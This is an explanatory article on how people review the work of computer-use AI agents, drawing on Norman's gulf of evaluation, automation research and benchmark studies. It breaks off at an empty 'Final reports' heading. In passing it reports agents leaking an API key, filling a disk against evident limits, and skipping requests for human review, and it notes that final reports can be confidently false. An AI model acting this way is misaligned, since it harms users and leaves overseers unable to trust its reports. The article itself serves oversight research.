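# Norman's gulf of evaluation and the human review of computer-use agents

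## What a computer-use agent is and what it leaves for a reviewer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software through its graphical interface. It reads the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types. Many agents also run terminal commands or drive a browser with code. People use them to fill in forms, reconcile invoices, change settings in desktop programs and test apps. The person who sets the task often does something else while the agent works, and afterwards a reviewer, who may be the same person, has to judge what the agent did. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the term "gulf of evaluation" for the distance between a system's actual state and what a person can perceive, interpret and judge of it. How wide the gulf is for a reviewer depends first on how the agent works and what a run leaves behind.

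### The agent's loop

At the centre of the agent is a language model that can read images as well as text. The model does not control the machine directly. A second program, the surrounding software, passes requests and results between the two. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation that this AI company publishes for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a cycle of four steps:

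1. The developer's program sends the model a task in words, together with a list of the tools the model may call.
2. The model replies with one or more requests, such as a screenshot, a left click at the point 512, 742, or a string of text to type.
3. The surrounding software performs each request on a real or virtual computer and returns the result. For a screenshot the result is an image. For a click, a short text such as "OK" is enough.
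4. The model reads the results and asks for further actions, until it replies with plain text and no request. The loop then ends, and that text is the agent's final report.

The two numbers in a click request give the click's position in pixels, measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. The request does not have to name the button at that position.

Some agents receive a text description of the screen as well as a picture. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), a study of why these agents are slow, describes two additions to plain screenshots. The first is an accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements in a window, including those out of sight, with their roles, names and values. The second is Set-of-Marks, which overlays an identifying label on each clickable element in the screenshot. In the study's tests, the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds to generate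 and could add thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to every step.

Agent S2, the agent that Abhyankar and her co-authors timed, calls a language model separately after each action to check from the new screenshot whether the action achieved its goal. Claude, by contrast, sometimes continues without checking whether an action worked, according to Anthropic, which suggests that developers instruct it to take a screenshot after each step and state what the screenshot shows.

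Computer-use agents are also moving away from taking a screenshot after every action. Claude can return a batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, which the surrounding software runs in order, stopping at the first failure. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a short script to operate the interface, so that a single call can contain many actions, loops and conditions. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long test tasks from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, Claude Opus 4.8 with batching on made about 482 tool calls per task in 103 turns of observing and acting, or nearly five calls a turn. A reviewer of such a run can find several actions between one screenshot and the next.

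Agents may do much of their work without using the screen. Across the *OSWorld 2.0* runs whose actions the researchers classified, mouse clicks made up 27.4% of actions and terminal commands 24.7%. One model, GPT-5.5, devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists another test set, WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks deliberately combine graphical, terminal, code and browser work. Consumer products also mix methods. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a direct connection to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then a browser, and operates the screen only when neither will do.

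### The trace and who writes it

Everything a run leaves for the reviewer makes up its trace. The parts differ in who or what produces them.

| Part of the trace | What it holds | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Pictures of the display at particular moments | The surrounding software, often at the model's request |
| Action log | Clicks with coordinates, keystrokes, tool calls, often with times | The surrounding software, which records the requests the model makes |
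| Accessibility tree or page code | A text description of the elements in a window or web page | The application or website that the agent is operating |
| Terminal output | Whatever the agent's commands print | The programs the agent runs, including scripts the model wrote |
| Reasoning text | The model's account of what it sees and intends | The model |
| Final report | The closing message about what the agent did | The model |

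It matters who produced each record because a model that misreads the screen will probably repeat the mistake in its reasoning text and final report. A screenshot does not depend on how the model read the screen, though the model often decides when to take one. Terminal output comes from the machine, but in the set-up OpenAI recommends, the model's script selects which values to print and which images to return.

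A reviewer also needs to know whether the action log records the actions the model requested or the actions that were executed. In OpenAI's tool for structured mouse and keyboard actions, each call has a status, and OpenAI notes that "completed" means only that the model has finished generating the call. The surrounding software still has to execute it.

Product designers then choose whether to show each part of the trace as an image, a line in a log, a prose summary, or a live page, and a reviewer rarely sees the raw version.

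### Application state

All these records are indirect evidence of the application state, which is what the program, account or file actually holds after the run, regardless of what the screen showed. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, for example, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company portal. It must find the right amount among noisy receipts, match it to email and bank records, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The employer will pay according to the amount, account code and attachments that the portal holds after submission, regardless of the agent's message that it has submitted the claim.

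*OSWorld 2.0* scores its benchmark by checking the final state directly against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, since there may be several good ways to reach the same result. Code does most of the checking, and a language model's judgement accounts for 11.5% of the total score. This works because the researchers host the 31 websites themselves and have written down in advance what a correct result contains. An ordinary reviewer usually doesn't control the websites or have a written description of the correct result.

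Direct checks are possible on a small scale outside benchmarks. In an OpenAI demonstration for developers, an agent types a note into an editor and saves it, and a separate program then reads the saved file instead of relying on a screenshot of the editor. In live mode, the demonstration won't start if the note is already there, because a note left by an earlier run could pass the check. A review display can also lag behind the work. OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that changes its coding agent, Codex, makes through desktop apps may not appear in the review pane until the app has saved them to disk and the project tracks them.

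The state also includes things nobody asked about. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, an agent pushed a repository to GitLab, a code-hosting service, as instructed, but also leaked an API key (a password for programs) in one of the project's files. A reviewer who only checked whether the repository had arrived would have passed that run. In another, the agent noticed that about 398 MB of disk space remained, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

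### Before, during and after

A person can review an agent's work by approving a plan or a step beforehand, watching the run, or checking the result afterwards. Current products offer some form of each, but they differ in how much they show the reviewer.

An agent may need approval both for where it works and for individual actions it takes there. Claude asks before it uses each application on the user's computer. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine, asks by default before it visits a new website. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that permission for a site does not remove the need to confirm an important action there, such as a booking or a payment. OpenAI's rules for developers grade actions by the consent they need. The user must personally take the last step of changing a password. The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, sends something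 to a third party or confirms a financial transaction. It may upload a file or log in to a site without asking again if the original instruction allowed it. OpenAI also tells developers to let the agent finish the safe work first and ask only at the point of risk, so the question may reach the user long after the task began.

Batches and scripts complicate approval. Anthropic advises developers to check for consent before every action within a batch, because a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn. OpenAI's sample program uses a cruder check, printing the whole script and asking the user to type "yes". The user then has to predict from the code what it will do to the screen. OpenAI presents this as a conservative demonstration and expects real products to apply the rules for individual actions.

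Review has a further weakness if the model itself decides when to ask for it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building company agents, can send a request for review by email or show it beside the activity log. In its preview documentation, Microsoft warns that the model may not ask when a person would have wanted it to pause, or may ask when no pause is needed, and says not to treat these requests as a safety guarantee.

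Watching is easiest when the agent works in a visible window. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a browser in a side panel next to the task, where Claude clicks and types while the user watches. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and the agent see the same page, and the user can attach comments to particular elements, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains. With the cloud browser, progress updates appear in the conversation and the user can take control through a link.

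But users of the same products also have good reasons to look away. The cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows so that the owner can keep using the machine, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, notifies the user when Claude is done. Anthropic still asks users to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, and OpenAI asks Codex users to stay present for account, payment and security settings. People who use the agent to save time will probably find that advice hard to follow, which makes it more important to check the work afterwards.

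For that check the cloud browser's instructions say little more than that the user should examine the result and its sources before relying on it. Copilot Studio offers much more. Its monitoring panel, which Microsoft also documents as a preview feature, holds:

- a replay of the run as a series of screenshots;
- an activity list with the type, coordinates and time of each action;
- a summary with the instruction, the duration, the number of actions and the number of times the agent turned to a human;
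- the websites and applications the agent opened and the credentials it used.

Microsoft promotes these records to teams that need to know "what happened, why it happened, and where". The detailed logs are kept for seven days by default, and an administrator can store them without screenshots, although the ordinary transcript still includes its own screenshots. Only the person who made the computer-use tool can open the detailed logs, so a colleague whose account the agent has changed may have far less information to review.

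ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired, similarly gave users and company compliance staff different evidence about the same run. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that users could see the model's reasoning and a trace of its actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page adds that screenshots stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it. According to the same page, the logs for compliance staff included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions.

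### How long the tasks are

The amount of evidence has grown as tasks have become longer. In the first version of OSWorld, a person needed a median of about two minutes per task, and agents took roughly 30 steps. The median in *OSWorld 2.0* is about 1.6 hours of human work, and 69.6% of the tasks take a skilled person more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7, working one action at a time, needed 318 tool calls on average. *OSWorld 2.0* uses long tasks by design, so its median reflects the kind of work that companies now hope to delegate rather than everyday use, where a request may be as small as tracking a parcel.

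These are hours of human labour, and an agent's running time can be quite different. In 2025 Abhyankar and colleagues watched one agent take 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimated would take a typical user under 30 seconds. They also found that the leading agents of that year took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the task required. A reviewer has to read the extra steps to learn that they were harmless. If each call takes roughly ten seconds to review, 318 calls take about 53 minutes, more than half the time a person would need to do the median task from scratch. Reviewers will therefore skim the calls, check a sample or turn to the final report.

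A reviewer would mostly find work that is partly right. The best agent in the June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. Anthropic has released stronger models since. In the *OSWorld 2.0* runs, the agents typically handled individual actions well but went wrong by dropping a constraint, missing a message that arrived midway or guessing when they should have asked. A trace can contain any of these errors among hundreds of actions that look correct. When can a person tell from such a trace what happened?

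## Norman's gulf of evaluation and how far it fits a reviewer

Norman developed the gulf of evaluation for people who operate a device themselves and then check what happened. A reviewer of a computer-use agent judges the agent's work, often from a record of a finished run. Much of the theory still applies, but it needs one addition and leaves some things out.

### The two gulfs and the seven stages

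People think about a task in terms of what they want, while a machine has only its controls and its physical state. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) illustrates this mismatch with a bathtub. The bather cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the taps control the amounts of hot and cold water. If hot and cold come out of separate spouts, the bather also has trouble telling whether the mixture is right. A spout that mixes the water solves that second problem.

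Norman describes two gulfs between person and machine, an image he credits to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. The gulf of execution runs from the person's goals to the machine, and the person crosses it by working out what to do. The gulf of evaluation runs from the machine's state back to those goals, and the person crosses it by working out what happened and whether it was what they wanted.

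The revised edition of Norman's book *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013) divides an action into seven stages. Someone reading at dusk, one of the book's examples, might go through them like this:

1. Form the goal: more light.
2. Plan the action: turn on the lamp rather than open the curtains.
3. Specify the movements: reach over with the left hand.
4. Perform them.
5. Perceive the state of the world: the bulb is glowing.
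6. Interpret it: the lamp is on.
7. Compare the outcome with the goal: the page is now bright enough to read.

Stages two to four cross the gulf of execution, and stages five to seven cross the gulf of evaluation. Norman offers the list as an approximation. People skip some stages and repeat others. An earlier version had four stages, and in the 1986 chapter he doubts that clean, separable stages exist.

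The gulf of evaluation can widen during a single task. Norman once helped his landlady with a jammed filing cabinet. When she released the catch and pulled the handle, nothing moved, so the action had obviously failed. Norman then twisted the front panel and pushed it, but he could not tell whether he was getting any closer to opening the cabinet.

Feedback and a conceptual model, meaning an idea of how the device works, help a person cross the gulf. Norman's own refrigerator offered little of either. It had one control labelled for the freezer and another for fresh food, but apparently only one cooling unit and one thermostat, so each control affected both compartments. The instructions told the owner to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle, and Norman points out that by then a person may have forgotten what they changed.

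Users form their model from what Norman calls the system image: the device's appearance and behaviour, its manual, and anything else they can find out about it. The designer can't explain their own model to each user in person, so users have to learn it from the system image. For a reviewer, the system image includes the agent's trace and documentation. The reviewer has to form two models from it, one of the application and one of the agent that operated it. A reviewer who knows the expense portal well can still take "completed" in the agent's log to mean that a click was executed.

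### Semantic and articulatory distance

Displays differ in how much work they leave to the person reading them. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) divides that work into two distances. One is semantic distance, the gap between what the output means and what the person wants to know. In the paper's example, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level. The operator can work out the rate, but only by watching the meter for a while and remembering earlier readings. A display of the rate itself removes the calculation.

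Articulatory distance is the gap between the form of the output and its meaning. A table of numbers and a moving graph can show the same information about a changing quantity, so their semantic distance is the same. The graph has the shorter articulatory distance because a rising line resembles a rising quantity. The two distances correspond to Norman's last two stages, since people cross the articulatory distance when they interpret a display and the semantic distance when they evaluate what it means for their goal.

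A logged click at the point 512, 742 is far from the reviewer in both articulatory and semantic distance, because the reviewer has to find the point on a picture of the screen and then work out what a click there has to do with charging an expense to the right account. A screenshot looks like the screen it records, which shortens the articulatory distance, but it may not show the account code. Both distances are shortest for a final report written in plain words and in the terms of the task, such as "The claim is submitted and charged to the right account."

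That last case shows that the theory assumes a display is connected to the system it describes. The meter and the rate display are both connected to the tank, so they differ only in how easy they are to use. A final report has no such connection to the application state, and if the model misread the screen, the report will be short, clear and false. *The Design of Everyday Things* defines the gulf of evaluation by the effort a person needs to interpret the device's state and judge how well it meets their intentions. By that measure, a confident false report makes the gulf look narrow, so for a reviewer the measure has to include accuracy as well as effort.

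Hutchins and colleagues discuss something close to this problem when they contrast two kinds of interface. In a "model world", such as a desktop where the user drags icons, the display changes as the user acts on it, and the user can treat an icon as if it were the file. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange descriptions of a world that the interface does not show. Michael Lewis's *Designing for Human-Agent Interaction*, a 1998 article that uses an early version of Norman's model to organise research on software agents, similarly distinguishes an environment the user works in directly from an agent that acts as an intermediary. A computer-use agent combines the two, since it works in a model world built for people to see and manipulate, while its user converses with it. A reviewer who reads only the conversation cannot see the objects they care about, and so loses the main advantage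 of the graphical interface.

### When the agent did the work

The users Norman describes choose their own actions, and his theory relies on this more than Norman acknowledges. Someone who has just pulled a drawer handle knows where to look and what ought to change. A reviewer didn't choose the agent's actions, so they first have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

Another of Norman's examples, a letter written on a 1980s word processor, shows how much a user knows without needing a record. The writer prints a draft, decides that it doesn't look right, and intends to improve its appearance. The writer then settles on a second intention, to replace indented paragraphs with block paragraphs. On that system this requires two more, to change every ".pp" in the source file to ".sp" and to format the file again and see the result. Norman calls this the problem of level: a person has to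 match several levels of outcome with several levels of intention, and ordinary displays don't help.

The writer knows all four intentions because he or she formed them. When an agent does the job, the user supplies only the first intention, and the action log shows a series of replacements in a file. Each replacement may be correct while the letter still looks bad. A reviewer who checks the replacements against the agent's stated plan will pass the letter, because the work matches the third intention and the reviewer didn't check it against the first. A reviewer who didn't set the task may know even the first intention only from the wording of the request.

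A reviewer also can't experiment on a record such as a screenshot, whereas Norman opened the filing cabinet by trying one thing after another until a bang with his palm released the drawer. A reviewer can experiment by opening the application itself, but its state may have changed since the agent finished.

Review also differs from Norman's model when the reviewer relies on the agent's own final report. The user of an ordinary display has to do the perceiving, interpreting and comparing, but the report already contains the results of all three, so a reviewer who accepts it has done none of them.

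There is still a good case for keeping the concept, because Norman never restricted evaluation to people who had just acted. In the 1986 chapter, an operator monitoring a complex process sees an indicator drift out of range, diagnoses the cause and only then forms a goal. Evaluation here includes checking whether the diagnosis was right. *The Design of Everyday Things* calls this event-driven behaviour and starts its cycle with the three evaluation stages. The book also mentions asking someone else to turn on the lamp as one way to get more light. Someone else then performs the action, but whoever wanted the light still has to see whether there is enough.

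### Norman on people who supervise machines

Norman later applied the same ideas to automation. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a three-engine airliner that had just levelled off at 35,000 feet and was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot compensated for the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel further and further. Anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel turn, but at first nobody noticed. The second officer did notice that the gauge for the third tank was falling, although he was feeding all the engines from the second. When he mentioned it, the captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was away, the captain noticed the wheel. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

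The information was in front of the crew. Norman took part in an informal repetition of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the second officer there also missed the wheel, although he had read the accident report. A single informal run proves little, but it suggests that people who know about a cue can still miss it while they are busy with something else.

Norman then asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. To the captain, this would also be automation, but the first officer would probably have mentioned that he was having to correct more and more. Norman concludes that the lack of feedback is to blame, not automation itself. Designers understandably leave feedback out because the equipment does its job without it. Likewise, an agent that can finish a task by script never needs a picture that a person could check.

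In 1989 nobody knew how to build equipment that would comment on its own work the way a colleague does. Computer-use agents now produce such comments all the time, but the fuel leak suggests that these meet Norman's demand only if the reviewer has something to look at besides the agent's account. The second officer did not know what was wrong, and his remark was useful because it sent two people to look at the wing and the wheel. An agent's note that a form behaved oddly can help a reviewer in the same way.

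### Ironies of automation and the out-of-the-loop problem

Human factors research offers a different explanation of why supervision fails, starting with the person instead of the display. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) argues that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves tasks that only someone in active control could do well. A company installs an automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working.

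Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She adds that managers sometimes respond by making operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and decisions about the process that the raw readings do not contain. Someone called in suddenly has had no time to do this. Deeper knowledge of how a plant behaves comes only from controlling it and seeing the effects, so people who only monitor it will not acquire that knowledge.

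Bainbridge also argues that if a computer decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, no display will let the person check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and they have no sound basis for doing so if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Where people must monitor the details, Bainbridge recommends that the computer use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

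Not all of this applies to someone reviewing a finished run. The reviewer can stop, go back and take a break, and doesn't have to take control of a plant within seconds. Agents' errors are also still too common for the vigilance results to carry over directly. On long tasks like those in *OSWorld 2.0*, most runs fell short somewhere. As agents improve, reviewers will see longer stretches of correct work, and their position will become more like that of Bainbridge's operators. The argument about superior judgement is weaker for an expense claim the reviewer could have filled in than for work the reviewer doesn't know how to do.

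Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested a related idea by having participants do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from coded rules. When the system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts about a situation and understanding them, so it overlaps with Norman's stages of perceiving and interpreting. Endsley and Kiris call the slow recovery the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide it into trouble detecting that a system has failed and trouble understanding what state it is in.

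Endsley and Kiris considered several causes for the loss of awareness, including complacency, a change in the feedback people receive, and a shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it. Their results suggested that this shift was the most likely cause, and people who kept more control lost less awareness. This conflicts with Norman's 1989 diagnosis that the main problem is a lack of feedback. If Norman was right, a better trace should largely restore a reviewer's understanding, but if the main problem is passivity, the trace will help a reviewer who has to work with it much more than one who only looks it over. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman himself puts more emphasis on the person, arguing that people who supervise automation that nearly always works become complacent. Endsley and Kiris's experiment does not show which explanation holds for reviewers,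 because it measured how quickly people recovered from a failure during a task, not how accurately they judged a finished one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this tradition to AI agents. They argue that long use of agents, including the work of overseeing them, wears down the skills that oversight needs. They add that users must get the task done and supervise the agent at the same time, while plans, tool calls and reasoning arrive faster than anyone can review them. Their remedies include deliberately adding friction to make people stop and think. This is a position paper, and its evidence on lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI and automation. But it considers how a year of approving an agent's work may change the reviewer, which the gulf of evaluation leaves out because it describes one person facing one display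 at one time.

### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, describe another gulf, which users of language models face before they act. They argue that conventional software design assumes users already know what they want. Someone who clicks the "Bold" button has already decided what to make bold, but someone who asks a language model to "write a toast for Taylor" has not yet decided how long the toast should be, what the occasion is or whether it should be funny. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between that initial intention and a prompt that would get a good result. It has three parts: not knowing what the model can do, not knowing how to instruct it, and not knowing what to expect from its output.

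Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users no longer have to specify each action, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because the output is harder to predict and judge. The claim about evaluation is theoretical, and the paper reports no measurements to support it. It does fit computer-use agents, whose users can start hundreds of actions with one sentence.

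The new gulf adds to Norman's two without replacing either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also treats it as a new difficulty alongside two persistent ones. It matters for a reviewer at the final stage of evaluation, because a person who never worked out what a good result would be has nothing definite to compare the outcome with. If the request was only to tidy up a shared folder, two careful reviewers who agree on everything the agent did can still disagree about whether any of it was a mistake.

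### A measure of detection

Norman's theory contains no number that would show whether one trace is better for a reviewer than another. The formula below is this reference's own analysis. It turns the three evaluation stages into probabilities and adds one in front, because a reviewer depends on a record:

detection = P(error recorded) × P(noticed, if recorded) × P(understood, if noticed) × P(compared with the right goal, if understood)

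Detection here is the chance that a reviewer recognises a particular error as an error. The detection rate is the average of that chance over many wrong results. Because each probability is conditional on the one before it, multiplying them doesn't require the stages to be independent. The calculation does assume that the reviewer has to get through all four stages. Norman warned about this kind of simplification, since real people go back and forth between stages.

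An error counts as recorded if a person could tell from the evidence available to the reviewer that it happened. If the reviewer can open the application, whatever is visible there counts as recorded too. In his paper on automation, Norman borrows an example from Shoshana Zuboff's study of a paper mill. The operators used to walk the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. After the mill moved them to a glass control room, they had only meters and displays, which did not give them the same information. However carefully they read a meter, they could not learn from it about something it didn't measure.

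In the fuel leak, the control wheel was recorded in this sense but not noticed. An agent's omissions are even harder to notice, because the log has no line for a missing step.

A reviewer can also notice a sign and misread it. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer saw that the aircraft was too low and told the captain, who did not reply. The captain had become incapacitated and may already have been dead. But he hardly ever replied to such calls, and often flew low, so the first officer took the silence as normal. Nothing in this cockpit was automated, and Norman uses the case to argue that poor feedback causes trouble with or without automation. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Sparse feedback from an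 agent carries the same danger, because if the agent rarely mentions difficulties, a reviewer can learn very little from a run in which it mentions none.

The last factor applies to the letter that had the correct replacements but looked bad. The reviewer understands exactly what the agent did but judges it against the wrong standard.

If, for example, the trace records 90% of errors, and the reviewer notices 70% of those, understands 80% of what they notice, and compares 90% of what they understand with the right goal, the reviewer would detect about 45% of all errors (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). More than half would get through, even though no single stage loses more than 30% of the errors that reach it. If all four rates were 90%, the reviewer would still detect only about 66%.

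If the product highlights suspicious steps and noticing rises to 0.9, detection rises to 0.58. But the highlights may also encourage the reviewer to glance at each marked step without reading what surrounds it. If that lowers understanding from 0.8 to 0.62, detection falls back to 0.45.

| Illustrative case | Recorded | Noticed | Understood | Compared with right goal | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
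| Plain trace | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Highlighting, equally careful reading | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Highlighting, somewhat hastier reading | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Highlighting, much hastier reading | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Detection can never be higher than the smallest factor, so if the trace records only half of the errors, no improvement in layout or training will let a reviewer detect more than half. A fixed improvement also raises detection most when it is made to the lowest factor. In the plain trace, raising noticing by 0.1 adds about 0.065 to detection, while raising recording by the same amount adds 0.05.

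These numbers also precisely define the two possible outcomes of a new medium. A medium narrows the gulf of evaluation if detection rises for the same reviewing time. It shifts the difficulty if one factor rises while another falls. Both can happen together. In the third row of the table, understanding has dropped, but detection is still higher than with the plain trace. The last row shows only a shift, because the reviewer sees more of the errors but catches no more of them.

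The condition about time is necessary because people find more in almost any record when they study it for longer. If a full replay takes an hour to review and a summary takes five minutes, a higher detection rate for the replay may be due only to the extra 55 minutes, so it doesn't show that the replay is the better medium.

A fair comparison must include false alarms as well as detection, since a reviewer who rejects every run has a perfect detection rate but is useless. The false alarm rate is the share of correct results that the reviewer calls wrong. A medium that makes reviewers more suspicious in general will raise both rates without narrowing the gulf of evaluation.

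The formula applies to one error at a time, and a long run may contain several. If a run has three errors and a reviewer has an independent 45% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is about 83%, but the chance of catching all three is only 9%. Review is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to trust the run than for repairing it. In practice, the errors in a run often share a cause, such as one misread figure copied into several places, so the real chances will differ.

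Finally, the four factors are much harder to observe than their product. An experiment that asks people whether a run succeeded measures only the verdict, and it counts a reviewer as correct even if they reject a bad run for a mistaken reason. To separate the factors, an experimenter has to check what the trace contains, ask reviewers to point to the error, and have them explain why it matters for the task.

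## What screenshots, action logs and agents' reports contain

The first factor in the detection formula is the chance that the trace records an error at all. It depends only on the trace, so researchers can study it without asking anyone to review a run. Most of these studies covered coding, web or phone agents, so their figures are only a rough guide to agents that operate a whole desktop.

### Screenshots

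A screenshot shows the visible part of the screen at one moment. Agents usually take one every three to five seconds, according to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026). Anything that appears and disappears between screenshots is missed, such as a brief notice that a file could not be saved. Screenshots capture only single frames of a video and no sound. One of Li and Shi's test pages rotates through five customer reviews and asks how many mention the word "excellent". Each screenshot shows at most one review, so a human reviewer who has only the last screenshot cannot check the answer.

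The timing of a screenshot also affects what it proves. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) cite an average delay of 6.51 seconds between an agent's observation of the screen and its action on the desktop benchmark OSWorld. They ran two agents on 100 OSWorld tasks and counted two kinds of timing failure. In 9.6% of one agent's steps and 11.4% of the other's, the agent took its next screenshot before the screen had finished reacting to the last action. In about 17% of steps, an action that suited the screenshot no longer suited the screen by the time the agent carried it out. OSWorld's screens mostly stay still, so the figures may well be higher for live dashboards and busy websites.

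A screenshot taken too early may show a reviewer a half-loaded page, or a page before it changes. An outdated screenshot can make a wrong click look right. In a colour-matching game that Su and colleagues used, an agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click, so the click would have landed on orange. Their monitoring software detected the change and cancelled the click. Had the click gone through, a reviewer who marked the logged coordinates on the agent's screenshot would have seen a correct click on cyan.

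A screenshot also leaves out whatever lies below the visible area, behind another window or inside a closed menu. A text description of the page can include those things, but it can also omit something visible on the screen. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes an agent that received only the page elements a retrieval model had selected. The selection omitted a dialog open in front of the page, so the agent kept clicking without effect on the flight search form behind it. It then tried the keyboard, landed in the browser's address bar by accident and reloaded the page, which closed the dialog. To someone reading only the selected text, the clicks on the form would have looked sensible.

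### Action logs

Even a complete action log can give a reader very little information. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Shift+H, which types a capital H in a text field but can jump to a heading when a screen reader is on. A click on a Save button and the shortcut Ctrl+S do the same thing but are logged differently. To interpret any of these entries, a reader has to know which element the action affected and what changed afterwards.

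Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built a system called MAP that reconstructs this information at four levels. An operation is the raw input, such as a click. Its function and consequence are what it did in the interface, such as selecting a button and closing a dialog box. A method is a procedure made up of several of these steps, such as adding page numbers to a document. A goal is the larger outcome the person or agent wanted. MAP uses fixed rules to assign the operations and functions, and a language model to infer most of the rest.

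To test MAP, the researchers labelled 30 traces by hand, which took about 25 minutes per trace. MAP's labels matched theirs for 77.3% to 87.3% of actions on average, depending on the type of label. When MAP and the researchers disagreed about a method, it was usually because they had put the boundary between two procedures in different places. MAP also found no recorded effect on the interface for 5.7% of a standard agent's actions, compared with 4.3% for sighted people who did the same tasks. A reviewer can't tell from such an entry alone whether the click missed its target or the recording software failed to capture the result.

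Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, which compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 work tasks. The raw recordings of people's work averaged 5,831 actions each. Merging consecutive key presses, consecutive scrolls and rapid double clicks reduced that to 981. The agents' runs averaged about 34 steps, partly because an agent can type an entire file in one action.

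Wang and colleagues then grouped the actions into workflows. Their software cuts a recording wherever two consecutive screenshots differ sharply. A language model then merges neighbouring pieces that belong together, labels each piece with its purpose and combines smaller goals into larger ones. In a further check, a language model classed the actions as fitting the stated purpose in 95.6% of the steps in agents' workflows. This check agreed fairly well with human judgement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.637, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

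A workflow is much easier to read than a list of clicks, but it includes a model's interpretation, and the list's main advantage is that no model wrote it. A label such as "submit the expense claim" describes the apparent purpose of the clicks and would fit equally well if the portal had rejected the claim.

### How much of a run a reviewer needs

Most steps in a run have no bearing on whether its result is right. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured the proportion for web agents. Two researchers read 96 runs, 22 from a set of time-consuming research questions and 74 from a set of tasks on ordinary websites. They marked each step a person would need to trace or verify how the agent reached its answer, including search terms, filters and sort orders as well as the pages that supplied the facts. They did not mark failed attempts, repeated retries, scrolling or the loading of home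 pages. The two agreed closely (kappa 0.803).

| Average per run | Total | Needed to verify the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12.26 | 3.09 | 25% |
| Pages visited | 5.18 | 2.20 | 42% |

A reviewer of the whole log reads about four steps to find one that matters. Links to the visited pages are much shorter but can omit steps that matter. If the agent sorted flats by price and filtered them by location, the link may open the site without either setting, and the reviewer has to reconstruct the search.

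The other 75% of steps are not necessarily safe to delete, though, because the annotators looked for what supported the answer the agent gave. They set aside abandoned searches, one of which might have led to a cheaper flat. If the agent failed to apply a necessary filter, there was no step to mark. The agents behind these runs had scored only about 40% on the two benchmarks, so many of the marked steps probably support a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues used the annotations to build a tool that automatically picks out evidence pages, then tried it with 14 users.

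### Final reports

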